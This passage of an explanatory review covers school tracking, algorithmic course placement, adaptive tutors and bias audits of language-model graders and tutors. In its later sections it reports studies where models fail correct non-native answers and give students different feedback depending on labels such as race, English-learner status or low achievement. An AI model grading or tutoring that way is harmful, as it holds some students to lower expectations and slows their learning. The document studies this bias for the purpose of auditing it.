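Researchers can keep such differences out by running an experiment. *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2010) reports one from western Kenya. In 2005, 121 primary schools with only one first-grade class received money for a second teacher and split the class in two. In 60 of these schools, chosen at random, the half of the children with the highest achievement went into one class and the rest into the other. The other 61 schools divided the children at random. In every school, teachers were also assigned to the two classes at random.

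After 18 months, children in the tracking schools scored 0.14 SD higher on average than children in the other schools. After adjusting for earlier scores, the advantage was 0.19 SD for the top half and 0.16 SD for the bottom half. A year after the experiment ended, when nearly all the children were back in undivided classes, the tracking schools were still 0.16 SD ahead.

Duflo and colleagues also compared children just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Two children in the middle of a school's ranking have almost the same marks, but one joins the upper class and the other the lower, where average earlier scores are 1.6 SD apart. If the choice of class affected these children's learning, final scores would jump at the cut-off. The researchers found no significant jump. The best children in the lower class did about as well as the weakest in the upper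 class, and both did better than similar children in schools without tracking.

It seems odd that such different classmates made no difference. Duflo and colleagues explain it with a model in which, leaving out chance, a child's final score $y$ is

$$y = x + f(\bar{x}) + g(e)\,h(|x - x^*|)$$

where $x$ is the child's starting score, $\bar{x}$ is the average starting score of the classmates, $e$ is the teacher's effort and $x^*$ is the level at which the teacher pitches the lesson. The value of $h$ falls as the lesson moves away from the child's level, and it reaches zero when the child can no longer follow.

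Kenyan teachers have reason to pitch their lessons to stronger pupils, because what incentives they have depend on an exam at the end of eighth grade, and many weaker pupils drop out before then. In a mixed class, the lessons may therefore be too hard for the weakest children. A teacher who has only the bottom half can teach at a lower level. A middling child in that class has weaker classmates and a teacher who works less hard, but the lessons are closer to her level. According to the model, these effects cancelled each other out almost exactly, which the researchers find somewhat surprising.

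Nobody recorded what the teachers taught, so the evidence that they adjusted their lessons to each class is indirect. In mathematics, the lower classes gained most on the easiest questions and the upper classes on the harder ones, which fits this explanation. But weak pupils might improve most on easy questions under any good programme.

Sorting gave teachers an opportunity to help the weaker children, but not all of them took it. Low-scoring children gained from tracking if they had one of the new teachers on short contracts, but not if they had a permanent civil servant. On surprise visits, researchers found the contract teachers in class and teaching 74 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the civil servants. Civil servants taught more when they had the upper class of a tracking school, but not when they had the lower one.

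These results don't contradict Terrin and Triventi's meta-analysis, which covered only secondary schools. The experiment also gave both classes equal resources, which many school systems do not. Duflo and colleagues warn that tracking could harm weaker students where the best teachers are assigned to the strongest students. They also cite research from Finland, where students from lower-ability backgrounds did better after the country ended school tracking.

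### When the placement is wrong

Students near a cut-off are also the most likely to end up in the wrong track. *The long-run effects of secondary school track assignment* (Borghans, Diris and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in theory, a cut-off is best placed when a student exactly at it would do equally well in either track. If she would do better in the higher track, the cut-off is too high. By this standard, the Kenyan schools set theirs at about the right level.

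The stakes are higher in Germany, where children enter a low, medium or high track at about age ten. The high track prepares them for university and the others for apprenticeships, and only about 2 percent of students switch during middle school. *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* (Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg, 2017) uses birthdays to measure how much the first placement matters. Children born just before 1 July usually start school a year earlier than those born just after, so June children are among the youngest in their class and July children among the oldest. At age ten, being almost a year older can easily be mistaken for greater ability. In recent data from Bavaria and Hesse, children born in July were 5.2 percentage points more likely than those born in June to be in the high track at age 14, and 4.2 points less likely to be in the low track.

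The researchers then compared the wages of men born between 1961 and 1976, from age 30 onwards. After adjusting for work experience, they found that men born in June and July earned practically the same. They used birth date as an instrument, much as Hill and Jones used teachers' optimism, and estimated that a higher track changed wages by between −2.5 and +0.9 percent, depending on the method. Given the margin of error, the effect could be several percent in either direction, but that is still much less than the overall wage gaps of 16 percent between the medium and low tracks and 23 percent between the high and medium tracks.

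Dustmann and colleagues attribute this to students changing direction later. After tenth grade, medium-track students can move to an academic school, including some designed for them, and some high-track students never go to university. So a child the school underrated at ten could still catch up at sixteen. But birthdays only affect the track of children near a cut-off, so we can learn little from this result about a very able child in the low track.

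The Dutch evidence is less reassuring. De Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink (2023), in *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*, studied the advice that primary-school teachers give in sixth grade. Teachers assign each student to one of five tracks in March, and can move a student up if they score above a cut-off on a standardized test in April or May. Between 50 and 90 percent of the students whose placement depended on the cut-off were "trapped in track", meaning they ended up in the higher track only if they had started there. For most of them, the teacher's original placement was therefore too low. Borghans and colleagues also found that higher tracks raised later earnings in the Netherlands, unlike in Germany.

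Test scores help teachers correct such mistakes, but they also lead to new ones. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, estimate that upward revisions increased the share of students successfully placed in more demanding tracks by at least 6 percent, but misplaced 7 percent of weaker students. Whether this is a good trade depends on how easily each kind of mistake can be corrected later. A student placed too high will probably get low marks and can move down, but one placed too low may never get a chance to show that she could do harder work.

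### Replacing a placement test with an algorithm

Schools would have fewer mistakes to correct if their first predictions were better. The best evidence that predictions can be improved comes from American community colleges, which admit anyone who has finished high school. Most use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level courses or must first take remedial ones, which cost money but do not count towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) replaced the test with an algorithm for some of the 12,526 new students it studied at seven colleges in New York State.

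The algorithm had to be simple enough to run in the colleges' existing software. Using the records of earlier students, the researchers fitted an equation for each college and subject that typically looked like this:

$$P(\text{grade of C or better}) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \times \text{high-school grades} + \alpha_2 \times \text{test score} + \dots$$

The remaining terms included the type of diploma and the years since high school. Students went straight into the college-level course if their predicted chance of a C or better was above a cut-off. Faculty at the colleges chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates the same as before. Each student was then randomly assigned to be placed by either the test or the algorithm, and neither the students nor their instructors knew which was used.

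| Effect of the algorithm | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that changed | 23% | 55% |
| Share of changes that moved the student up | 67% | 90% |
| Increase in students taking the college-level course in the first term | 2.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Increase in students passing it in the first term | 1.9 points | 7 points |

Students whom the algorithm placed took 1.1 fewer remedial credits and earned about half a college credit more than students whom the test placed. They passed 63 percent of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64 percent in the test group. The algorithm was also better at choosing who should take the college-level course. Students whom only the algorithm recommended had pass rates 10 percentage points higher in mathematics, and 12 points higher in English, than those whom only the test recommended.

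The colleges changed their method of prediction, but they also let many more students into college-level courses. Among students already in the English course, test scores explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who passed, so the test was probably keeping out many students who would have done just as well. The colleges could have let some of them in without an algorithm by lowering the required score.

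The test also put some groups at a disadvantage. At the one college where the researchers could check this, Black students were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be placed in college-level mathematics than white students who were equally likely to pass. The algorithm reduced this gap to 6 or 7 points, and the gap in English from 21 points to almost nothing. Across the seven colleges, however, it increased placements in college-level mathematics less for Hispanic students than for white students.

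Any algorithm of this kind lacks evidence about the students a college wrongly kept out of the college-level course, because the college only finds out whether a student can pass if it lets her take it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. At the same college, 99 percent of students in English and 93 percent in mathematics would have qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two methods. Since chance decided which method applied, the researchers could observe how nearly every kind of student did in that course.

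They used these results to test what happens when a model learns only from students the test would have let in. They measured the model's error by taking the difference between the predicted chance of passing and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), squaring it and averaging over students. Restricting the data hardly changed the error in mathematics, but in English it raised the error from 0.23 to 0.39. That is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every student a 50 percent chance.

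Even a perfect prediction of who will pass would not settle where a student should go. A student with a 40 percent chance of passing the college-level course may still be better off taking it if the remedial course would teach her little. The relevant comparison is between what she would achieve in each course:

$$\text{benefit} = E[\text{credits} \mid \text{college-level course}] - E[\text{credits} \mid \text{remedial course}]$$

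where $E$ stands for the expected number. Bergman and colleagues estimated this benefit from the students on whom the two methods disagreed, since chance had in effect decided their placement. By this measure, only 10 percent of students would do better in the remedial course in mathematics, and only 6 percent in English. An algorithm that placed students by expected benefit would therefore send almost everyone to the college-level course.

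### What makes a low placement harmful

Whether sorting widens the gaps depends largely on what students get in the lower track. In Kenya, they got lessons they could follow, at least when the teacher came to class. In the New York colleges, most seem to have got little more than a delay. With more accurate prediction, fewer students end up in such a course by mistake, but it doesn't help the students still placed there.

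Placing students accurately at entry matters most when they cannot easily move later. In German schools, important decisions about ten-year-olds depended partly on their birthdays, but the students near the cut-offs seem to have suffered little lasting harm, probably because they could change direction at sixteen. In the Netherlands, many students near the cut-offs never made up for starting too low.

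An adaptive tutor could correct a low placement more easily than any of these systems, because moving a student up takes no new school, teacher or timetable. But it needs evidence that she is ready to move. The colleges had high-school grades, which did not depend on their own placement decisions, while Dana's tutor had only her answers to exercises it had chosen.

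## How can an adaptive tutor turn an early error into a lower path?

A tutor that judges a student only by her answers can start with a wrong estimate and still correct it quickly. Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It uses a few lines of arithmetic to estimate, from a student's sequence of answers, which skills she has mastered.

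### Why a bad start usually washes out

The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, set out the formulas. Let $L$ be the current probability that she knows the skill, $S$ the chance that she slips and gets an exercise wrong although she knows it, and $G$ the chance that she guesses right although she doesn't. After an answer, the probability becomes

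$$L' = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S)+(1-L)G} \ \text{ if correct,} \qquad L' = \frac{LS}{LS+(1-L)(1-G)} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

She may also have learned the skill from the exercise itself. If the chance of that is $T$, the new estimate is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L' + (1-L')\,T$$

The tutor keeps setting exercises on the skill until the estimate passes a mastery threshold, then moves on to the next skill. The threshold is typically 0.95, according to *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019).

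Suppose $S$ is 0.1, $G$ is 0.2 and $T$ is 0.1. The tutor starts Dana at 0.2 after her bad quiz and starts a classmate at 0.5. Both then answer every question correctly.

| Correct answers so far | Classmate | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 3 | (has moved on) | 0.97 |

Starting low gives Dana one extra exercise. A wrong answer sets a student back only a little more. If the classmate gets the first exercise wrong, the estimate drops from 0.5 to exactly 0.2, and three correct answers then finish the skill. With these settings, no string of wrong answers can push the estimate below about 0.11, and even from there three correct answers in a row are enough to finish it.

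Adaptive tests, which choose each question to suit the current estimate of a student's ability, can recover more slowly from early errors. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that early mistakes by able students can leave them considerably underestimated even after 45 questions. Lucky guesses by weaker students caused much less error. *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* describes how a careless answer near the start can lead to a series of badly chosen questions. GMAC's *Guess Again* (2011) used data from a live adaptive exam to simulate runs of correct answers at different points, and rejected the popular belief that the first questions count most. This is consistent with Rulison and Loken's result because it concerns lucky answers rather than early mistakes.

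A test also ends after a limited number of questions, while a tutor keeps collecting answers for months. Designers can speed up the recovery too. Rulison and Loken got better estimates from a model that allows for careless slips. Math Garden, a Dutch practice program, adjusts a student's rating in larger steps when it is clearly rising or falling, as *Balancing stability and flexibility* explains.

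So an early underestimate of a student's ability keeps the student on a lower path only if later evidence is biased in the same direction or depends on the estimate itself. Evidence depends on the estimate when, for example, the tutor sets only exercises that match its low estimate.

### A tutor with a faulty grader

*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one mathematical model. The learner's ability, a number between 0 and 1, rises when an exercise is close to her level and otherwise slowly declines as she forgets. An estimator raises its estimate of her ability after each success and lowers it after each failure. The content policy uses this estimate to choose exercises that she should pass at a fixed target rate.

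The fourth part is a grader, such as a language model that grades written answers. It makes no mistakes with most students, but for one group, such as non-native English writers, it marks a correct answer wrong with probability $e$.

We can work out what happens to that group in a few steps. Let $\theta$ be a student's ability, $\beta$ the difficulty of the exercise, and $s$ the logistic function from Duolingo's model. She answers correctly with probability $s(\theta-\beta)$, but the grader passes only a share $1-e$ of those answers. The policy adjusts the difficulty until the pass rate equals its target $p^*$:

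$$(1-e)\,s(\theta-\beta) = p^*$$

When the grader marks more of her correct answers wrong, the exercises look too hard for her, and the policy makes them easier until her pass rate is back on target. She therefore works further and further below her ability.

In the simplest version of the model, she learns only while $\theta-\beta$ is smaller than $w$, the width of the useful difficulty range. At the edge of that range her true success rate is $s(w)$. Setting $\theta-\beta$ equal to $w$ in the equation gives the error rate at which learning stops:

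$$e^* = 1 - \frac{p^*}{s(w)}$$

With $w = 0.12$, she stops learning from exercises once she gets more than 53 percent of them right. If the policy targets 51 percent, the threshold $e^*$ is just under 4 percent.

At an error rate of 2 percent, the policy settles on exercises 0.08 below her ability. She gets 52 percent of them right, 51 percent pass, and she keeps learning, though on easier material than she needs. At 5 percent, the exercises end up 0.15 below her ability, which is outside the useful range. She stops learning and loses 0.2 percent of her ability per exercise, so if she began at 0.5, she is down to 0.41 after a hundred exercises. As her ability falls, the policy lowers the difficulty to match. This keeps the pass rate at its target of 51 percent, so the tutor's own records show no sign of a problem.

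### What happens to simulated students

The sudden stop comes from the assumption that an exercise either teaches fully or not at all. Kamalov and colleagues replaced that assumption with a smooth decline in a simulation of 10,000 learners who each did 100 exercises, and ran the simulation 50 times. Both groups started with an average ability of 0.5, and the grader's errors affected a fifth of the learners. The policy matched difficulty to the ability estimate, which means a target success rate of 50 percent. The simulation used a slightly flatter success curve, and with these settings the formula again gives a threshold of about 4 percent.

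With a 5 percent error rate, the affected group finished at 0.884 and the others at 0.922. The researchers then repeated the experiment using a neural network as the estimator, trained to predict answers on 24,000 simulated records that contained no grading errors. The table shows how far the affected group finished behind the others with each estimator.

| Correct answers wrongly failed | Affected group's final ability, simple estimator | Gap, simple estimator | Gap, neural network |
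|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.922 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| 2% | 0.909 | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| 5% | 0.884 | 0.038 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.833 | 0.089 | −0.001 |
| 15% | 0.774 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.715 | 0.206 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.616 | 0.306 | 0.086 |

The gap grows steadily, and somewhat faster at higher error rates, with no jump at 4 percent. Even when the grader marked 30 percent of correct answers wrong, the affected students still improved on average, but too little. Kamalov and colleagues calculate that the smooth learning rule moves the point of collapse to about 8 percent, but these averages show no collapse there either.

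With the neural network, the gap disappears at the researchers' baseline error rate. The network still slightly underestimated the affected students and gave them easier exercises, but it followed everyone's progress more closely than the simple estimator did, which left more room before the exercises became too easy. The simple estimator lagged behind all the students. It estimated the affected group's ability at 0.593 when the true value was 0.884, and the other students' at 0.682 when the true value was 0.922. Much of the harm in the main experiment therefore depends on the estimator being slow to register progress.

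The simulation also confirms that a bad starting estimate has little effect by itself. When every student's estimate started 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high, the gap varied only between 0.044 and 0.031, because the starting value stopped affecting the estimate within a few tens of exercises. The gap persists because the grader keeps making the same mistake.

### Testing students again

Kamalov and colleagues propose re-testing students whom the tutor may be underrating. When a student's estimated ability stays well below most other students' for five exercises in a row, the program gives her an exercise slightly harder than her estimated level. If she passes, the program raises its estimate at least to the difficulty of that exercise.

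At a 5 percent error rate, re-testing cut the gap from 0.038 to 0.003. Standard methods of exploration, in which a program sometimes tries an option that doesn't look best in order to learn more, reduced it less. Choosing a random difficulty one time in ten barely helped (0.035). A method that leans towards optimistic estimates halved the gap (0.018). Drawing the difficulty at random from the range the program considers plausible also halved it (0.019), but only by holding everyone back. With that method, the affected group ended at 0.836 and the others at 0.856.

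Kamalov and colleagues conclude that generic exploration cannot replace a correction aimed at fairness, but the experiment can't show whether the timing of the re-tests or the one-way correction produced most of the improvement. Re-testing also lifted the students whom the grader treated correctly, from 0.922 to 0.975, a gain larger than the whole gap between the groups. The simple estimator underrates everyone, so a rule that raises estimates after a pass helps everyone, and the exploration methods had no such rule. With the neural network, there was no gap to close at 5 percent, but re-testing removed a gap of 0.086 at 30 percent.

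A single pass is also weak evidence in this model. A student has a 45 percent chance of passing an exercise 0.3 above her ability, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the estimate after one pass does little harm when most estimates are too low, but it could lead a tutor with accurate estimates to overrate many students.

Real students may also dislike being tested on harder material, and nearly half of the re-tests in the simulation ended in failure. In a version where each failure stopped a student from learning for five exercises and lowered her estimate by 0.10, the gap was still only 0.008. But the final ability of the affected group, the students the re-tests were meant to help, fell from 0.972 to 0.947.

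### How easy do real tutors make their exercises?

The threshold formula works only if the tutor's target success rate is below 53 percent, and most tutors that publish a target aim higher. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prowise Learn, a family of Dutch programs that includes Math Garden and has about 40,000 players a week. Players choose a success rate of 90, 75 or 60 percent. An adaptive test works best at 50 percent, but developers of practice programs consider that too discouraging and usually aim for 75 percent or more.

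With a 75 percent target, the model implies that students learn nothing even from a perfect grader, because all their exercises are too easy. The useful range of difficulty must be wider in reality, or programs like Math Garden would be pointless. The simulation is similarly limited by its flat success curve, which gives the strongest possible student only a 67 percent chance of getting the easiest possible exercise right.

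The formula is still informative if we read $s(w)$ as the success rate at which practice stops being useful. Suppose that rate is 90 percent. A tutor that aims for 75 percent then has a threshold of 17 percent, far above the error rates in the main experiment. But if the tutor aims for 90 percent and practice stops being useful at 95 percent, the threshold falls back to about 5 percent. The danger depends on how close the target is to the point where exercises become too easy, and cautious tutors that keep success rates high may be closer to that point than they appear.

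Some designers aim near 50 percent. Shoelace Learning's *50% Accuracy and the Goldilocks Rule* says that players of the company's own learning game start to show real growth above 50 percent accuracy. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, propose a policy that earns more reward for harder exercises, but only if the student solves them. For a student at the middle of the ability scale, their formula implies that the best success rate is about 47 percent on one of their four datasets and 73 percent on another. A tutor that aims near 50 percent could put students in the range where the original threshold applies.

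Girard and colleagues also use logs from existing tutors to estimate how exercise difficulty varies with students' ability, and how that relationship changes over a sequence of exercises. The method can reveal whether a tutor gives everyone much the same material or consistently gives some students work that is too easy. However, it infers ability from the same graded answers that the tutor used, so a biased grader would distort its results too.

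The other crucial assumption is that easy exercises teach nothing. When Kamalov and colleagues let students learn at a quarter of the normal rate from exercises outside the useful range, the gap at a 5 percent error rate shrank from 0.038 to 0.008. The affected students would have learned the material, but the tutor still badly underestimated their ability, putting it at about 0.64 when it was actually 0.97.

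*Learning Gains from Online Math Practice at Varying Difficulty Levels* provides some evidence from more than 37,000 American students who used IXL, a practice platform. Exercises below a student's grade level helped lower achievers but not higher achievers. This supports the assumption for higher achievers, who have the most to lose from a tutor that underrates them. The gentler version of the model seems more accurate for lower achievers, though they too gained most from exercises at their own grade level. The comparison is only a rough test, because grade level is not the same as difficulty for a particular student, and students who practise harder material may differ in other ways.

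### Do AI graders fail correct answers?

To find a realistic error rate, Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers to short science and maths questions, once in standard American English and once with features of second-language writing, such as missing articles. Three small language models graded the answers, with instructions to ignore grammar and fluency. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed two of the 40 second-language answers and none of the standard ones. The other two models passed every answer.

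Those two answers are the evidence for the 5 percent error rate. If the model had no bias, two disagreements would still point the same way half the time, which is what the reported p-value of 0.5 means. The model's confidence is slightly better evidence of bias, since it was on average 5.5 percentage points lower for the second-language versions (p = 0.043). The other two models showed almost no such drop.

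Larger models have shown clearer bias, though mostly in essays. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) took correct answers to 60 questions and rewrote each in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Two models with about 70 billion parameters graded them from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content. Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points with one model and 0.90 with the other, and informal language lowered them by 1.90 and 1.20. Programming scores barely changed. In mathematics, the only statistically significant result was a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing.

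An algebra tutor that checks a number against the right answer may therefore not have this problem, while a tutor that grades essays might. A lost point on an essay is hard to translate into the model's error rate, because a lower mark is not the same as failing a correct answer. Some people would also argue that style is part of a good essay, although the instructions excluded it here.

With real students' essays, it is also hard to tell scoring bias from real differences in the writing. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found that a model's scores were consistently off in one direction for writers with certain first languages, but left open whether this was bias or a real difference in proficiency. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that scoring errors for non-native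 writers increased when the model correctly identified them as non-native. This suggests bias, but essays that are easy to recognise as non-native may also be harder to grade.

### Unequal practice

A tutor can also put some students on a lower path by misjudging how fast they learn, even if it grades perfectly. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated fast learners, who had a 30 percent chance of picking up a skill from each exercise, and slow learners, who had a 5 percent chance. They fitted a Bayesian knowledge tracing model to a mixture of the two, and the fitted model had a single learning rate of just under 10 percent for everyone. The tutor then moved 5.5 percent of the slow learners on before they had the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of the fast ones.

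Here the tutor *over*estimates the weaker students, so they get too little practice. The next skill may depend on the one they missed, so small gaps could add up over a course. The tutor is still much fairer than giving everyone the same number of exercises. A teacher who didn't adapt would have to set about 46 unnecessary exercises per student to get the gap that small.

Fitting a separate model to each group brought the figures to 3.0 and 2.0 percent. But this only worked because the simulated students learned the way the model assumed, all at once. When Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who improved gradually, again with a separate model for each group, slow learners had a 45 percent chance of getting the next exercise right when the tutor declared mastery, compared with 56 percent for fast learners. Newer methods, such as the one in *Predictive, Scalable and Interpretable Knowledge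 Tracing on Structured Domains* (Zhou, Bamler and colleagues, 2024), estimate how quickly each student forgets, among other traits. But data about each student is limited, so these estimates are least certain for newcomers.

Something similar has happened with real students. Corbett and Anderson noticed in 1994 that their tutor gave above-average students more remedial exercises than they needed and below-average students too few. Even after they adjusted the model to each student, weaker students tended to score lower on the final test, though the tutor had predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material. Khan Academy found that students who took longer to get ten exercises right in a row were more likely to get the next one wrong than students who did so immediately.

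### Stuck in a practice loop

Requiring more correct answers in a row before a student can move on makes it less likely that she moves on too early, but it can also keep her stuck. If she gets half of her exercises right, she needs 14 on average to get three in a row and 62 to get five in a row. A student who gets 80 percent right needs about five exercises to get three in a row, but about seven if the grader marks 15 percent of her correct answers wrong.

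Many platforms give students a similar problem right after a wrong answer. Lim, Pei and colleagues note in *When the Finish Line Moves* that researchers know fairly little about how different versions of this design affect performance and engagement outside the laboratory. If the extra practice teaches the student what she was missing, the loop of errors and extra practice ends by itself. If it only repeats an exercise she can't do, or one she could do all along, she falls behind the rest of her class even though the tutor is working as intended.

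### What a few hours of data can predict

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025) describes research with a reading game for children in Uganda and two mathematics programs in American middle schools. Using logs of two to five hours of activity, the researchers could predict fairly well which students would be in the top or bottom fifth on an outside test months later. The logs were about as useful as a separate test given at the start, though they could not predict exact scores. One of the best predictors was the share of problems a student had solved.

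The obvious explanation is that students who struggle in the first few hours often have real gaps in their knowledge that remain months later. But a tutor that uses those hours to choose the next months of exercises could also help keep these students behind. Neither the outside test nor the logs can separate the two explanations, because each student followed only one path.

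## Do AI tutors treat students differently, and what do students learn?

Researchers can test how a language model's estimate of a student affects its feedback by submitting the same essay twice, with a different description of the writer each time, and comparing the comments.

### The same essay with a different label

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers gave each essay to four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) with instructions to act as a middle-school English teacher and help the student revise it. In some runs, the prompt also included one sentence about the student, for example that she was Black, was unmotivated, or did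 not meet academic standards in the class.

They then looked for words that were more common under one label than under its counterpart. Leaving out a correction that steadies the results for rare words, they calculated for each word

$$\delta = \ln\frac{y_1}{n_1-y_1} - \ln\frac{y_2}{n_2-y_2}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the number of times the word occurs in the two sets of comments, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the total numbers of words. The first quantity, the log-odds ratio, measures how large the difference is, and $z$ measures how hard it is to explain by chance. Suppose each set has 50,000 words. If "should" occurs 300 times in one and 200 times in the other, $z$ is about 4.5. If it occurs 30 and 20 times, the ratio is the same but $z$ is only 1.4, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Tan and colleagues concentrated on words that passed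 the cut-off for more than one model and listed the top 20 for each label. The table gives a few from each list.

| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | High achievement | should, spelling, correct, error, unclear | consider, potential, nuanced, exploring, depth |
| English learner | No label | language, spelling, tense, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, detail |
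| Learning disability | No label | try, great, let's, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, specific |
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, systemic, our | should, evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, appreciate | specific, explain, claim, data |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, formal, nuanced |

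Students described in the prompt as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less criticism than their counterparts. White students more often got requests for evidence and a clearer argument. Hispanic students also got many corrections to their English, much as English learners did, although the essays were identical.

Students labeled "low achievement" instead got short corrections of spelling and grammar, while those labeled high achievers got more praise, along with suggestions for developing their ideas. Of all the labels, this one most resembles an ability estimate. If a tutoring program passed its low estimate of Dana to a language model, she might get help with her commas while a classmate with the same essay learned to answer a counterargument. Feedback and input, two of the four channels through which teachers' expectations reach pupils,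 would then both put her at a disadvantage.

Tan and colleagues measured the size of the effect by the share of words in each comment that came from a label's list. Without a label, 10.6 percent of the words came from the low-achievement list. The low-achievement label raised this to about 13 percent, and the high-achievement label lowered it to about 6 percent, so the models' default feedback was closer to what they gave students labeled low-achieving. The label "Black" nearly tripled the share of words from its list, from 1.0 to 2.9 percent.

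These increases partly result from the method, because the researchers chose the words because their use differed between the labels, then counted them in the same comments. Choosing the words from one half of the essays and counting them in the other half would have been a stricter test. The word lists for race and gender also changed a good deal with the essay topic. Only 24 to 38 percent of their top words were the same for both topics, compared with 63 to 72 percent for achievement, learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

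When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were much weaker and less consistent. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that teachers are unlikely to tell an AI tool a student's race, but many learning platforms already store past achievement and language status. So the labels for low achievement and English learners are probably the most realistic part of the experiment. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

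Different feedback can be fair. A student with a learning disability may benefit from advice to write shorter sentences. But the models could read the student's own essay, and a one-sentence description of the student still changed what they corrected. In the researchers' analysis, the label often affected the feedback about ten times as much as the student's actual characteristics or the quality of the essay did.

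### Tutoring a simulated student

Commenting on an essay takes one exchange, but a tutor has to respond to mistakes, give hints and decide when to reveal an answer. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations. Five language models tutored a simulated student, played by Llama-3.1-8B, on 907 questions in mathematics and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. (GPT-5-mini got only 30 percent of the questions because of the cost.) Only the tutor's instructions mentioned the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, so any consistent difference would come from the tutor.

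Another language model judged every turn the tutor took. It checked whether the tutor recognised the student's mistake, avoided giving away the answer, broke the problem into steps, offered a next step the student could act on, and corrected her without discouraging her or pretending she was right. The researchers also counted the tutor's turns, words and questions. Three human experts labelled 180 turns, and the model's judgements largely matched theirs.

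To compare two groups of students, Zhao and colleagues took the difference between their scores on each question and ranked these differences by size. The effect size is

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

where $W^+$ is the sum of the ranks on questions where the first group scored higher and $W^-$ is the sum where the second did. If the two groups come out even, $r$ is 0. The researchers treat 0.10 as large enough to matter, which means that one group gets 55 percent of the total and the other 45 percent.

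The bias took different forms in different subjects. In mathematics, the labels mainly affected whether tutors broke a problem into steps (up to 0.144) and whether they offered a usable next step (up to 0.169), while the tone of their corrections hardly changed. In physics and chemistry, tone changed the most, with effects of 0.129 to 0.294 in physics. First language and immigration background generally mattered more than gender or income.

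One of the tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of another, Qwen2.5-7B, that its developers trained with rewards for good teaching. The comparison suggests that this training moved the bias around rather than removing it:

| Measure | Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| Giving away answers | Chemistry | 0.121 | 0.045 |
| Recognising mistakes | Mathematics | 0.102 | 0.165 |
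| Recognising mistakes | Physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| First language, all five teaching measures | Mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |

This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it provides little evidence about training for good teaching in general. The figures are also averages that ignore the direction of each difference, so they show how unevenly a tutor treated two groups but not which group it treated better. Ignoring direction also lets chance inflate the averages. If 100 questions gave different scores for the two groups, an unbiased tutor would still average about 0.08. Effects near 0.10 may therefore be due to chance, but those above 0.20 are harder to explain that way.

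Zhao and colleagues found larger effects from names alone than Tan and colleagues did, at least in physics, where the effects averaged about 0.14, compared with 0.07 in the other two subjects. The results varied by model. GPT-5-mini reacted less to names than to explicit labels. Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to the labels, but names that signalled both gender and ethnicity had an effect of 0.205. The two teams used different measures (one counted words, the other judged teaching), and some of the disagreement may be noise.

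Using simulated students lets auditors repeat a lesson under a new label without exposing a child to bad teaching. But simulated students differ from real ones in how they make mistakes, persist and ask for help. The experiment also has no exam at the end, so it can't show whether a student would have learned less from a tutor that skipped a step.

### Who gets the teacher's attention

In many classrooms that use tutoring software, a teacher walks around helping individual students while the rest work on their own. A dashboard shows which students are stuck or have stopped working. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) studied how teachers divide their time in such classrooms, using records of 339 students in 14 American classes using MATHia, a mathematics tutor, in the 2022–23 school year. Teachers could press a button on the dashboard to record that they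 had helped a student.

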